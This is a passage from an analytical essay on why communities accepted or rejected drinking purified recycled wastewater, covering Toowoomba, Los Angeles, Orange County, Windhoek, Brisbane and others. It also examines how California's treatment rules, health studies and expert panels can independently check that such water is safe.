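In April 2000 the *Los Angeles Daily News* announced that the "toilet-to-tap" project was about to begin. Joel Wachs, the councilman who led the opposition, was running for mayor, not for re-election as Markus and Torres state. Wachs said of the residents, "it's their lives and they have to be consulted". He had attended earlier presentations to the council but said he had not understood then what the project would do. Supporters of the San Fernando Valley's secession from Los Angeles also campaigned against the project.

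Gerald Silver, who led a homeowners' group and was one of the first objectors, opposed the project at the meetings in 1990 because more water might bring more building, an objection that better water tests would not have answered. In 2000 he went to reporters and claimed that the city was poisoning the valley's water supply.

The department suspended the scheme within weeks. James Hahn, the city attorney, won the mayoral election in 2001 and ended the scheme permanently. According to Lim and Safford, he also made the department cut the pipeline to the basins where the water was to soak into the ground. The city had spent $55 million on the scheme.

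Accounts differ on whether the scheme ever ran. CP&DR reported at the time that the department stopped it days before it was due to begin. The engineer in charge told Sklar that it ran from October 1999 until June 2000 and delivered 62 acre-feet of water. The full scheme would have delivered more than that in a single day, so the engineer may have been describing trial runs.

Wachs lost the election. He later told Haefele (2021), in *Wastewater recycling got derailed in Los Angeles. Now it's back on track*, that the idea had "sounded gross" and that people came to accept it once officials explained it and spoke openly with them.

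### Toowoomba

Toowoomba is a city of about 95,000 people, 100 kilometres west of Brisbane. By 2005 its reservoirs were running low after years of poor rain. That June the council applied for federal money for a scheme in which recycled water would make up about a quarter of the city's supply. All nine councillors and every local member of the state and federal parliaments supported the application. The council announced the scheme on 1 July and planned to spend three years discussing it with residents.

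The scheme never got the three years. *When Public Opposition Defeats Alternative Water Projects* (Hurlimann and Dolnicar, 2010) reconstructs what happened from campaign material, blogs, interviews and a survey. A group called Citizens Against Drinking Sewage formed within three weeks of the announcement and held its first public meeting in August. By February 2006 its petition had 10,000 signatures. Three councillors and the local federal member of parliament withdrew their support. In March the federal government said it would pay its A$22.9 million share only if residents approved the scheme in a referendum.

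The council had to squeeze its three-year programme into about ten weeks. Its opponents had already been campaigning for more than six months, and Hurlimann and Dolnicar argue that residents by then judged all other information against what the opponents had told them. Two years later, one resident who supported reuse still remembered the council's booklet as a reply to the opposition group. WSAA's *All options on the table*, the Australian water industry's own account, calls Toowoomba a "classic case of how not to engage with the community".

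The opponents worried about the city's reputation as well as its residents' health. They predicted that people would call it "Poowoomba" and that tourists, retirees and food companies would stay away. Clive Berghofer, a millionaire property developer and former mayor, printed a newspaper to argue against the scheme. Some of the campaign pictures were lurid, including one titled "I don't want to die mummy", which appeared after the vote, when the argument had moved on to Brisbane. The opponents also complained, correctly, that Australia's national guidelines on recycled water did not yet cover indirect potable reuse.

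The council produced diagrams of seven treatment barriers, quoted doctors and academics, and listed other places that drank recycled water. It said the water would be as safe as the existing supply, but would not say it was 100% safe. This annoyed some residents, who said they felt like "lab rats". The council was right not to promise this, since no water supply is free of risk and the operator of a bad plant could have made the same promise. In *Lessons from Toowoomba*, a blog post written two weeks after the vote, Khan (2006) suggests comparing the risk with those people already accept, such as eating in restaurants or crossing the road.

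On 29 July 2006, 62% of voters in Toowoomba, Australia, rejected a plan to add purified recycled water to the city's drinking supply. The reservoirs were at about a fifth of their capacity, and two years later they had fallen to 11%.

In July 2008 the researchers interviewed eight residents and held a discussion with ten more. Several complained that both campaigns had been sales pitches. One participant asked for scientific information from someone at a university "who is not funded by a company building the plant", and the rest agreed. Such a source could support warranted trust, and the group needed one. A supporter of recycling assured the others that not even atoms could get through the filters, which is false. Khan had warned officials that such exaggerations would damage their credibility as soon as somebody checked them.

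The researchers then surveyed 200 residents in January 2009:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Recycled water would have to be strictly controlled | 96% |
| I need more information on how it is treated and how safe it is | 66% |
| It is OK if scientists approve of it for human consumption | 65% |
| I have no problem with recycled water | 50% |
| There are too many health risks | 45% |
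| Recycled water is disgusting | 37% |
| They should supply it without asking the public | 28% |

When asked what could influence their views on water, 89% of the residents surveyed chose research findings, 32% the government and 9% a politician. Hurlimann and Dolnicar conclude that residents were open-minded and that many regretted the result. But their survey cannot show that a longer campaign would have won in 2006, because the drought had worsened by the time they ran it. Brisbane, where the state had cancelled a promised vote, had also built its own recycling scheme by then, so Toowoomba would no longer have been the only Australian city drinking recycled water.

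Khan concluded that residents had rejected the process rather than the idea of drinking recycled water. This is only partly convincing, because many still found the water disgusting or too risky in 2009.

### Disgust

Rozin, Haddad and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and a smaller group of students for *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (2015). About 13% of the adults definitely refused to try recycled water, 49% were willing and 38% were unsure. People who were more easily disgusted were more likely to resist. A minority found the water unacceptable no matter how much it was treated, even if it ended up purer than what they already drank.

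The psychologists explain this by contagion, the intuition that something that has touched a disgusting thing stays contaminated even when nothing measurable remains. Carol Nemeroff, one of the researchers, told Live Science in *Would You Drink Recycled Sewage?* that engineers can remove the contaminants from the water but cannot "unhook its original identity as sewage". Another of the researchers, Brent Haddad, explained in NPR's *Why cleaned wastewater stays dirty in our minds* (2011) that people accept such water more easily after it has flowed through a stretch of river.

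Disgust helps explain why the phrase "toilet to tap" worked so well. It also explains why a list of standards for what is in the water may not help, since people are disgusted by where the water has been. But disgust does not explain why the schemes failed when they did. San Diego's project had wide support in 1994 but not in 1998, though the water would have come from the same sewers. In the San Gabriel Valley, a reporter found a few Miller drinkers in a bar who raised their eyebrows at the idea of recycled water in their beer, but none said they would change brands. And if only about one person in eight refuses outright, opponents need to win over many of the undecided to get a majority.

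Blaming disgust also suits water agencies, because it places the problem in the minds of the people who object. Several agencies helped pay for *The Psychology of Water Reclamation and Reuse*, a related report by four of the same researchers, including Haddad and Rozin. That does not make the findings wrong, but an agency that attributes every objection to disgust may overlook a question about who will get the water.

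### Distrust and unfair process

In Los Angeles, Wachs accused the water department of trying to slip the project past the public. In Toowoomba, few residents said that politicians could influence their views on water. The residents who came to San Diego's council committee thought that the city might experiment on them. This is evidence of distrust, but it does not show that the operators deserved it. *Supporters and Opponents of Potable Recycled Water* (Price, Fielding and Leviston, 2012), based on discussions with both groups in Toowoomba, found that each side paid more attention to information that fitted its values. Those values also affected how much people trusted the authorities and how risky they thought the water was. Some distrust may therefore have had little to do with how the council behaved.

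Distrust explains the San Gabriel Valley case least well. The leading opponent there was a company protecting its wells and brand, and voters re-elected a prominent supporter of the scheme.

Unfair process fits the refusals in Toowoomba and East Valley much better. Toowoomba's council applied for money before it consulted residents, then gave them only a yes-or-no choice. Khan argues that residents should have been able to compare recycling with other options, including saving water, building a dam and limiting the city's growth. In Los Angeles, the department had met its formal duties, but someone who moved to the valley after 1990 could easily have heard nothing about the project until the water was about to flow.

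San Diego is the difficult case for this explanation because it consulted early and widely, and its project still failed. The consultation may have been inadequate, and the fears of people near the Alvarado plant give some support to that view. But almost any consultation would look inadequate after a project failed, and if failure itself counts as proof of bad consultation, no case could contradict the explanation.

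### Cost and need

All three Californian schemes lost support when water was easier to get. San Diego had its deal with the farmers, and the San Gabriel Valley had more rain. A supporter of the East Valley scheme conceded in the Los Angeles Times (2000) that Los Angeles had enjoyed five years of plentiful water. East Valley water would also cost about $500 an acre-foot, compared with $431 for imported drinking water. A resident who believed every test result could still see no reason to pay more for water that seemed unpleasant.

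Toowoomba shows that a water shortage does not guarantee public acceptance of reuse. Residents rejected a reuse scheme that the federal government had offered to help fund, even though they could no longer use tap water on their gardens within two months of the vote. Perhaps many expected rain, or thought the government would find water elsewhere. The state did later decide to build a pipeline from Brisbane's main reservoir, at a much higher cost, according to WSAA.

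### Elections

Politics best explains the timing. San Diego's scheme had survived five years of scrutiny before candidates in close races made it an issue. In Los Angeles, the newspaper stories appeared as the mayoral race was beginning. Candidates risked little by opposing reuse, because its benefits were years away and the slogan was already available.

Elections, however, do not explain the opposition. Toowoomba's politicians at first supported the scheme unanimously, and some changed sides only after residents had organised against it. In the San Gabriel Valley, the anti-reuse campaign failed to unseat Fellow, but the scheme still did not go ahead.

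The explanations work better in combination. Opponents turned disgust into a slogan. Water was plentiful in California, so refusing the schemes seemed to do little harm. In Toowoomba, opponents had months to make their case unanswered because of the late start. San Diego had better treatment and better evidence than the San Gabriel Valley or East Valley, but these were not enough once candidates had a reason to attack the project and residents believed the city had chosen them to go first.

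## Schemes the public accepted

People in Windhoek, Orange County and Big Spring drink purified wastewater, and no protest has stopped the supply. Writers on potable reuse usually call such schemes accepted, though their circumstances differed. Orange County, California, went ahead when about a third of residents said they were in favour. Windhoek is a desert city with nowhere else to get water, and in Big Spring, Texas, many people did not know about the plant. In Brisbane, the state government cancelled a promised vote and built the scheme anyway, but nobody there has drunk the water.

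### Orange County's campaign

Orange County had been adding purified wastewater to its groundwater since 1976 to keep seawater out of wells near the coast. By the 1990s its water district wanted a much bigger plant. The county's sanitation district expected to need another pipe to carry treated sewage out to sea. A bigger plant would make that pipe unnecessary, so the sanitation district agreed to pay half the plant's cost. The two agencies first met about a joint project in January 1997, while San Diego was still pursuing its scheme. They started building only after all three Californian refusals.

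Their joint committee discussed public outreach at its first meeting, in March 1997, and by May the staff had invited 24 public affairs firms to bid for the work. The project team then surveyed 500 residents and held four focus groups. A quarter of those surveyed had heard of the project, and 37% worried about the safety of the water they already drank. The focus groups almost unanimously supported reverse osmosis. The committee also changed the project's name that year.

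In the campaign that Markus and Torres describe, staff approached business leaders, city councils and legislators before the general public, and collected letters of support from them. Staff gave over 125 talks in 1998, mostly without help from the consultants. Their written goals for the next phase included moving the project forward "without any negative movements from target audiences", which they could achieve even if people disliked the idea, as long as nobody objected.

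In 2000 the district polled residents again. 53% had heard of the project, and 36% favoured it, up from 19% three years earlier. Markus and Torres do not report how many of the rest opposed it and how many had no opinion. In the same poll, 60% agreed that even the best technology "can't get out all the impurities and germs" from sewer water, down from 71%. They were technically right about impurities, since traces of a few substances do get through. The district concluded from the result that it had to do more to convince people, and spent more on winning over doctors and scientists.

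That July the staff had asked for up to $600,000 for more outreach, including television and radio advertising. The committee gave them $110,000 and saw no need for the advertisements. On 28 March 2001 the boards of both agencies voted to go ahead. They had letters of support from 16 of the 23 cities in the area and from 12 chambers of commerce. They had no poll showing that most residents wanted the scheme, so acceptance at this point meant that nobody had organised against it.

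The campaign grew after the vote. By the time the district was ready to award the main construction contract, its staff and consultants had given more than 700 talks. They had also realised that they had made no organised effort to reach minority communities, which made up 43% of the population. Markus and Torres call this "a major oversight". Many Hispanic and Vietnamese residents distrusted tap water because the systems in their home countries had been poor. The staff sought support from clinics, community newspapers and a Vietnamese Catholic bishop. A similar gap in outreach had hurt San Diego, and Orange County may have been lucky that no candidate noticed its gap before 2001.

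By late 2004 the district had 36 public health and medical endorsements, 26 of them local. Some doctors would presumably have refused to endorse a scheme they thought dangerous, so the endorsements are some evidence that it was safe. But the staff chose whom to ask, and Markus and Torres do not say how many people declined or what the endorsers had examined before they signed.

In 2000 the district announced that it had found the carcinogen NDMA in water from its older plant. But before the new plant opened, it said little about the sewage side of the project and kept visitors away from the sanitation works, in case the sight put them off.

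The plant opened in January 2008 with no active opposition. The agencies then stopped polling residents and instead surveyed people who had toured the plant. Between July 2017 and June 2018, 93% of those surveyed supported adding purified recycled water to their drinking supply. The survey covers only visitors, about 70% of whom are students, so it can't show whether most county residents support the scheme, though they may well do so by now.

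### Outside studies of Orange County

This history comes from the district itself, and people who ran a successful campaign are likely to think it mattered. Markus, who managed the district, recalls its information officer saying early on that "this is not an engineering project, it's a PR project".

*Beyond User Acceptance* (Harris-Lovett, Binz and colleagues, 2015), by researchers from Berkeley and the Swiss water institute Eawag, reached similar conclusions. The researchers interviewed 20 experts, including utility managers, regulators and public relations consultants, but no residents. They also read reports and newspaper articles about several Californian schemes. They took friendly press coverage and the absence of organised opposition as signs that the public was content. Their only cited source for the absence of organised opposition in Orange County is an interview with someone who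 speaks of the district as "we". They disclose that their research centre received membership fees from organisations their interviewees represented.

A study from the University of Nevada, Reno, is more independent of the industry. Ormerod and Silvia (2017), in *Newspaper Coverage of Potable Water Recycling*, examined 158 articles about Orange County's scheme published between 2000 and 2016. They classed 72% as neutral, 28% as positive and none as negative. Many of the articles covered matters such as traffic delays during construction.

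The researchers were independent, but the newspapers relied heavily on the district for information. Most of the facts in the articles also appeared in the district's own fact sheet, and the articles most often quoted its general manager and two of its spokespeople. None cited a peer-reviewed paper. Ormerod and Silvia searched for the official names of the scheme and the older plant, so they would have missed any article that used only a phrase like "toilet to tap". They did not measure how readers reacted. They conclude that potable reuse in Orange County is "acceptable, or rather not contested", and "not contested" fits their evidence better.

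Their study also points to cost as a reason for the calm. Around the time the plant opened, the district paid $530 per acre-foot for imported water and $520 for recycled water. Government agencies contributed more than $90 million in subsidies, and the scheme had little effect on water bills. In Los Angeles, by contrast, East Valley's recycled water would have cost more than the imported supply. Orange County's residents therefore had less reason than those in Los Angeles to question paying for recycled water.

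### Windhoek

Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, has practised direct potable reuse since 1968. Scruggs, Pratesi and Fleck (2019), in *Direct potable water reuse in five arid inland communities*, cite reports that the city's plant has caused no significant harm to health in that time. They also repeat an earlier review's explanation that the first reuse schemes met little resistance because the public then trusted experts and governments to make decisions and seldom took part in them. This is difficult to establish for Windhoek because South Africa governed the territory under apartheid in 1968 and most of its people had no vote, so a lack of protest is poor evidence of trust.

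Necessity probably explains more. Franco-Quintero, Rizo-Maestre and Andújar-Montoya (2026), in *Reuse of Drinking Water in the Cities*, compared 25 places that had tried or considered potable reuse. They write that some people in Windhoek resisted at first, but the city was extremely dry and had no workable conventional source. Decades of safe operation later gave residents a better reason for confidence. A plant that made people ill would probably not have had the same record, although slow harm from chemicals is hard to detect.

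### Big Spring and Brownwood

Big Spring opened the first direct reuse plant in the United States in 2013, during a water shortage. Among interviewees, 40% there and 45% in Brownwood were unaware of their city's project, so they had not made a considered decision to tolerate it. *From toilet to tap*, a WHYY radio report made five years after the Big Spring plant opened, found that some residents who knew about it still did not support it.

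Brownwood is different because its project seems never to have supplied tap water. In 2012 the state's water board committed a $12 million loan to the direct reuse plant and other projects. By September 2014 the plant was on hold over water quality, according to Brownwood News' *Direct Potable Water Reuse in Brownwood* (2014). The Texas Water Development Board's *Water Reuse Facts* lists Big Spring's plant, a temporary one in Wichita Falls and two in preparation elsewhere, but not Brownwood's. The 45% were therefore unaware of a planned project, and should not be counted as people who accepted the water.

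Some people who had heard of Brownwood's plan objected to it. Reporting Texas (2012) quoted a local physician who thought the city should have started saving water years earlier, before turning to expensive technology. Officials in both cities answered public doubts by promising backup systems and strict testing, but these promises did not address the physician's complaint about saving water too late.

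Wichita Falls began direct reuse in 2014, under its most severe drought restrictions. When heavy rain refilled the reservoirs in 2015, the city stopped direct reuse and then redesigned the scheme as indirect reuse. Franco-Quintero and colleagues call the original support "apparent legitimacy", meaning that people went along with a poorly founded project because of the emergency.

### Brisbane

Queensland's government began a much larger scheme for Brisbane in July 2006, the month Toowoomba voted no. Three plants would purify wastewater and pump it into Lake Wivenhoe, the city's main reservoir. The government promised a public vote for March 2007. On 28 January the premier, Peter Beattie, called it off, saying that the water shortage had worsened and that recycled water would be a permanent part of the supply.

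The state's water commission had reported that 80% of the community supported the plan (Tortajada and Radcliffe, 2021, *Potable water reuse in Australia*). That much support would have won the government the vote easily, but the figure came from an agency that was recommending the scheme, and after Toowoomba, ministers had reason to doubt that support in a survey would last through a campaign.

The drought broke in 2008, and the builders finished the scheme that December. The commission had advised drinking the recycled water only in an emergency, when the region's dams fell below 40% of capacity. As the dams filled, people became less willing to pay for the scheme and less keen to drink its water. Recycled water also cost more than dam water, and state auditors found in 2013 that the case for the scheme had overstated its benefits. The plants supplied power stations for a time. One plant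 closed in 2012, and in March 2015 the government mothballed the whole A$2.4 billion scheme.

Water360's *South East Queensland Western Corridor Recycled Water Scheme* confirms that the scheme's water has never gone into the drinking supply. According to Seqwater, the state-owned water supplier, the regulator's current approval, issued in December 2023, covers only electricity generation and industry. In 2025 the scheme sold up to 2,576 million litres to industrial customers (Seqwater, 2026). At full capacity the plants could produce that much in 16 days. The region's reservoirs were 79% full at the end of the year.

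The plants remain in reserve for the next drought. Seqwater's *Recycled Water* says that two years are allowed for bringing all three back into full operation, and that adding the water to Lake Wivenhoe would need full government approval. It is still unclear whether Brisbane's residents, who tolerated the scheme's construction, would tolerate drinking its water.

### Acceptance without a choice

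People may accept recycled water more readily when officials don't offer them a choice. Scruggs and colleagues studied five communities in the inland American Southwest where officials had introduced direct reuse projects. They found that there was little public discussion of the options and that officials began educating people only after conceiving the project. Earlier researchers had advised utilities to do the opposite. Yet Scruggs and colleagues judged that the public had accepted direct reuse in every U.S. case that they knew of.

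Franco-Quintero and colleagues suggest why this might happen. If a town depends on the plant for its water, blocking it puts the supply at risk, so people with doubts may decide to live with them. Others may keep quiet because they have no organisation, allies or public meeting to go to. The researchers therefore do not count silence alone as acceptance. They also look for signs that people could have objected and that they trusted the authorities. By this stricter standard, they class Brownwood, and Cloudcroft in New Mexico, as places where people resisted, so they do not find the perfect record that Scruggs and colleagues describe.

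None of this proves that taking away the choice makes people accept the water. Scruggs and colleagues think that first-hand experience of scarcity, the small size of the communities and the way they are governed all had a strong influence. A town that is running out of water has less time to consult people and more reason to say yes. In some places, people were asked and said yes. At information days in Queensland in the 1990s, most attendees picked direct potable reuse as their first choice of water source, but officials decided against it. However, people who give up a day to hear about water supply are not typical voters.

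Even if removing the choice does raise acceptance, it would do so just as well at a plant with leaking membranes, so it would manufacture acceptance whether or not the plant was safe. It would also remove one way the town might discover the leak, because residents who expect to be ignored have little reason to look for faults.

### Nine kinds of legitimacy

Harris-Lovett and colleagues think researchers should study legitimacy instead of acceptance, because studying acceptance treats the public as an audience for experts. Legitimacy is a term from sociology for the general belief that what an organisation does is desirable or proper by a society's own standards. They adapt the sociologist Mark Suchman's division of legitimacy into three types. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, moral legitimacy from a judgement about what is good for society, and cognitive legitimacy from habit.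 These types divide further into nine dimensions. The last column of the table below applies the test of warranted trust to each dimension, which Harris-Lovett and colleagues do not do.

| Dimension | Why people support the scheme | What Orange County did | Would an unsafe plant look different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange (pragmatic) | They gain from it | Explained that it would secure the water supply | No |
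| Influence (pragmatic) | They have a say in it | Set up citizens' committees and focus groups | Only if members could investigate |
| Dispositional (pragmatic) | They think the utility means well | Announced a contamination problem | Somewhat |
| Consequential (moral) | It has a good record | Pointed to results since 1976 | Yes, if the monitoring was sound |
| Procedural (moral) | It follows careful routines | Tested for 335 chemicals, when the law required 122 | Yes, if outsiders saw the results |
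| Structural (moral) | It has good equipment | Built a modern laboratory on site | Somewhat |
| Personal (moral) | They trust its managers | Sent managers to give talks | Hardly |
| Comprehensibility (cognitive) | It fits their daily lives | Served the water from a tap | No |
| Taken-for-grantedness (cognitive) | They no longer question it | Described it as recycling | No |

The researchers hypothesise that the more of these dimensions a utility covers, the less likely it is to meet organised opposition. They credit Orange County with all nine, and argue that the utilities whose schemes failed relied almost entirely on good treatment technology and neglected other dimensions, especially trust in the organisation and careful procedures. They do not promise that covering all nine will work everywhere, and they warn utilities that covering them only for show will probably cause mistrust.

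The researchers' best example is a scheme in Dublin and San Ramon, in northern California, which residents stopped after the utility had built the plant. The utility had presented it as a way to get rid of wastewater, so the people who would drink the water could not see how they would benefit. A local newspaper asked why anyone should trust "a sewer company" with the water supply. The utility also argued that more water would allow more building, which had apparently been well received in Orange County but created opponents in the north. In *Legitimacy* (Jordi, 2015), Bernhard Truffer, one of the researchers, concludes that a utility has to fit its approach to local values and history and cannot simply copy one that worked elsewhere.

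San Diego fits the theory badly because its five years of outreach and its citizens' panel went well beyond technology. Defenders of the theory could reply that the outreach was shallow, as the fears near the Alvarado plant suggest. One of the experts they interviewed said of water managers in general, "They don't really want involvement, because they know what they want to do". But Orange County's outreach also missed minority communities at first, reaching them only after its boards had voted.

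Windhoek poses the opposite problem for the theory, because its scheme survived even though it started with no record of success and made little attempt to involve residents. One explanation within the theory is that a desperate need for water outweighed everything else. But if one dimension can make up for the absence of most of the others, counting how many a utility has covered does not reliably predict the outcome.

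The method is also somewhat circular. Harris-Lovett and colleagues knew which schemes had failed before they looked for the gaps, and they measured legitimacy partly by whether opposition groups had formed, even though they wanted legitimacy to explain that opposition. They gave Orange County its own scorecard but combined the other Californian schemes on one, so readers cannot tell which gap contributed to which scheme's failure.

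The theory is still a useful list of what a utility might neglect. But legitimacy depends on what people believe, which limits the theory's use to someone deciding whether to drink the water. Managers could give appealing talks and serve samples at a safe plant or an unsafe one. Managers of an unsafe plant would find it hard to imitate a good record and careful testing, but only if somebody outside the utility can check them.

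### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | What the utility or government offered | The public's say | Water supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windhoek | Political backing and publicity about water quality | Little at the start | Chronic scarcity | In use since 1968 |
| Orange County | Polls, a new name, over 700 talks, medical endorsements, tours and tastings, disclosure of a contaminant | Advisory committees, no vote | Growing demand, expensive imports | In use since 2008, no active opposition |
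| Big Spring | Promises of backup systems and strict testing | 40% of interviewees unaware of the project | Shortage | In use since 2013, some residents unhappy |
| Brisbane | Assurances that the need was urgent | Promised vote cancelled | Drought, then heavy rain | Built, never used for drinking |
| San Gabriel Valley | 14 years of virus tests and a health study from an existing plant | Elections to the water board | Shortage easing | Halved, then never built |
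| San Diego, 1990s | Pilot plant, expert panels, state approval, early outreach | Citizens' panel and hearings | Drought over, other water on offer | Cancelled by the council |
| East Valley | Health officials' approval, newspaper notices | Two meetings, ten years before opening | Plentiful | Suspended within weeks of the row |
| Toowoomba | Booklets, diagrams, doctors and academics, mostly in the last ten weeks | Referendum | Severe drought | 62% voted no |
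| Dublin and San Ramon | A way to dispose of wastewater and allow growth | Ballot measure | Little sense of need | Built, then stopped |

Both schemes in the table that went to a ballot failed, and none of those in use faced one. The ballots may not have caused the failures, since opponents often force a vote because a scheme is already in trouble. Toowoomba's referendum, for example, came only after opponents had been organising for months.

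Scarcity does not fully explain which schemes the public accepted either, since it was severe both in Windhoek, which accepted reuse, and in Toowoomba, which rejected it. Orange County and San Diego are a closer comparison, because they are in the same region, planned similar treatment and worked on their schemes at about the same time. But they still differed in several ways. Orange County had an older plant with a record and a sanitation district that would save money on a pipe, and two specialised boards made the decision. In San Diego the city council decided, and candidates in close races made an issue of the scheme. Because of these differences, nobody can say how much the 700 talks contributed to the different outcomes.

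The cases also influenced one another. Orange County's staff watched their neighbours fail and adjusted their campaign, and a nearby utility later hired some of Orange County's people and copied its methods. These successes are therefore not independent evidence that the methods work. Any list of outcomes also depends on when it was made, because San Diego later returned to potable reuse with a demonstration plant and Perth won support after a long trial.

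The table covers only nine schemes, which are included because somebody wrote about how they ended. Researchers are much less likely to study a plan that an engineer quietly dropped or a plant that opened without comment. Franco-Quintero and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their larger comparison, and their judgements are not always consistent. They class Brisbane's scheme as insufficiently justified when they compare justification with acceptance, but as sufficiently justified when they compare it with urgency.

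The table's most important omission is a plant found to be making people ill, so it cannot show whether Orange County's campaign would have worked equally well for unsafe water.

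## Independent testing of recycled water

A utility can give 700 talks whether its plant is good or bad, but it should have a harder time getting a bad plant through a competent test. Testers can sample the finished water, monitor each treatment step while the plant runs, or study the health of animals and people who drink the water, and each method catches different faults.

### What each check can detect

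In sampling, the most familiar check, a technician fills a bottle and a laboratory compares the contents with a list of limits. Sampling works well for chemicals that are on the list and in the water most of the time. Orange County found the carcinogen NDMA in its older plant's water by testing for it. For direct reuse, California requires utilities to sample for many chemicals, normally once a month and at three points: the treated wastewater entering the plant, the water leaving the last purification step, and the finished water. Utilities check for lead, nitrate and perchlorate every week. According to EPA's *Summary of California's Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation*, the state can add medicines, household products and treatment by-products to the list.

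Monthly samples can easily miss a fault that comes and goes. If a factory pours a solvent into the sewer on one day in twenty, the chance that 12 monthly samples all miss it is 0.95¹², or 54%. Sampling also cannot confirm that a plant removes enough viruses.

Continuous monitoring deals with both problems by checking the equipment, and operators can learn of a failure within minutes. But a membrane that is working perfectly may still let through a small molecule that nobody has thought to measure. California partly addresses this by requiring utilities to record total organic carbon at least every 15 minutes. Operators can see from a sudden rise that something has got through, but they can't identify it from that measurement.

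Health studies can detect harm from a chemical that no laboratory has identified, because researchers look for tumours or illness and do not need to know the cause. However, these studies are slow and miss small effects.

### California's rule for direct reuse

The California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen Control* requires a direct reuse plant to be designed to remove at least 20 logs of viruses, 14 of *Giardia* (a parasite that causes diarrhoea) and 15 of *Cryptosporidium*. Each log is a tenfold reduction, so 20 logs would leave one virus in 100 billion billion.

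Recycled water does not need that much microbe removal on a normal day. The California State Water Board's *Derivation of Log Removal Values* explains the figures, which the board first worked out for a draft of the rule. Its staff took the highest concentration of each microbe they expected in raw sewage. They then calculated how much could remain in the water if drinking two litres a day was to infect no more than one person in 10,000 each year.

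| | Viruses | *Giardia* | *Cryptosporidium* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expected in a litre of sewage | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Most allowed in a litre of drinking water | 0.00000033 | 0.0000068 | 0.00000014 |
| Logs needed | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Logs added in case of a failure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Logs the plant must be designed for | 20 | 14 | 15 |

The figure for viruses is conservative because it comes from a test that counts norovirus genes, some of which may belong to viruses that can no longer infect anyone. It is also a thousand times WHO's indicative norovirus level, which is one reason California requires 16 logs where WHO's default is 9.5.

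The extra four logs allow for a power cut that turns off all the ultraviolet lamps for 15 minutes once a year. The lamps provide up to six logs, so without them the water could contain a million times as many viruses. Fifteen minutes is 1/96 of a day. Averaged over the whole day, the number of viruses would rise by a factor of about

1,000,000 ÷ 96 ≈ 10,000

which is four logs. The board used a computer model, but this rough sum gives the same answer. A plant designed for 20 logs would still average 16 on the day of the power cut.

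Once running, the plant must achieve the full 20, 14 and 15 logs at least 90% of the time each month. The control system must automatically stop the supply if it detects removal below 16, 10 or 11 logs. The plant needs at least four separate processes for each microbe, and no process can count for more than six logs. The processes must normally include a membrane, a chemical disinfectant and ultraviolet light, so a utility cannot reach 20 logs by installing four identical machines, which would all fail in the same way.

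A utility gets no credit for a treatment step unless its instruments show that the step is working, so a broken sensor counts against the plant. This makes the monitoring much better evidence than it would be if missing data were taken to mean that the step was working.

WateReuse California (2024), an industry association, points out that the requirements for direct reuse "greatly exceed" those for indirect reuse through groundwater, which are 12, 10 and 10 logs. Some of the extra logs only make up for the time the water no longer spends underground, so the higher requirements do not make direct reuse safer.

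The state writes the rule, but the utility runs the instruments, arranges the sampling and reports the results. Anyone who relies on those results trusts the utility to report them honestly and the state to notice if it doesn't.

### Rats and residents

Denver ran a demonstration plant for direct reuse in the 1980s and early 1990s. Toxicologists extracted the organic residue from its purified water and gave it to rats for two years, at up to 500 times its original concentration. They found no harm they could attribute to the residue.

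The high dose was necessary because a few dozen rats cannot reliably reveal a rare effect. If the residue causes a tumour in one rat in 100, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of 50 rats given it will develop one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tumour, the residue would have to cause tumours in about 6% of the rats. In practice the rate would have to be higher, since old rats often get tumours anyway. Raising the dose makes a harmful chemical easier to detect, but chemicals that evaporate or escape extraction never reach the rats. Results in rats also may not apply to people.

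Researchers at the Montebello Forebay compared rates of illness and death among people in areas that received recycled water with rates in areas that did not. They found no link between the water and disease.

The smallest effect such a study can detect depends mainly on the number of cases. A district that normally has 200 cases of some cancer each year could easily have 28 more or fewer by chance (twice the square root of 200), a change of 14%. If the water caused 10% more cases, a single year's figures might not show it. Ten years of figures would, because chance would then move the total of 2,000 by only about 4.5%.

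This assumes that everyone in the district drinks the same water for the whole ten years. But people move, and many drink recycled water mixed with other supplies. If only a fifth of residents were exposed long enough to be harmed, a 10% increase among them would be a 2% increase across the district, and even the ten-year study would probably miss it.

Harm from microbes at the level California allows would be even harder to detect. The limit is one infection per 10,000 people a year, or ten a year in a district of 100,000, and nobody would notice ten extra stomach infections. Health studies can rule out a disaster, but they cannot show that a plant meets its limit, so residents depend on monitoring for that.

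### Who appoints, pays, sees and publishes

Utilities and their critics often call their own experts independent. A check is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result controls who appoints and pays the experts, which data they see, or whether their findings are published.

Many American utilities get their expert panels from the National Water Research Institute (NWRI). In 2009, San Diego asked it to form one to review the city's new demonstration project (NWRI, 2009). The panel's report carries a notice that the opinions are the panel's own. Having an institute pick the experts is better than having the city pick them, but the city still chose the institute. The institute also has ties to the industry. The letterhead on its 2005 letter to San Diego listed water agencies, including the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power and the Orange County Water District, without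 explaining their role (NWRI, 2005).

Another of its panels advised on a study of water quality and health in the Santa Ana River, which helps to refill Orange County's aquifer. The panel's report, NWRI (2004), includes a tribute to a former director of the Orange County Water District. The panel agreed with the district's general manager that the former director was "an icon in the water industry". This doesn't show that the panel got the science wrong, but a resident who wanted outsiders to check the district's work might have hoped for a panel that was more independent of the district.

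People outside the industry can find it hard to take part. Garabedian (2017), in *Friends Comment Letter*, complained to California's water board that companies and agencies that discharge wastewater dominated the board's consultations. The letter also says that Garabedian's environmental group had been unwelcome since 2008 at meetings run by a research body whose panels the board relied on. This is one side's account, but it raises a fair concern about who gets to question the experts.

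Regulators are more independent of the utilities, but not completely. *Of Dreamliners and Drinking Water* (Binz, Razavian and Kiparsky, 2017) warns that state agencies may lack the money and expertise to oversee complex purification plants. In California, non-profit organisations from the reuse community lent regulators experts to help draft the standards, and the paper says this sometimes involved conflicts of interest.

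It may also be impossible for a panel to be both completely independent and expert. Many people who understand reverse osmosis have worked for a utility or for a company that sells membranes, and a panel with no such ties might miss a fault that an insider would recognise at once. When panel members do have ties to the industry, publishing their reasoning as well as their verdict helps, because other experts can then check that reasoning.

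### Picking a verdict

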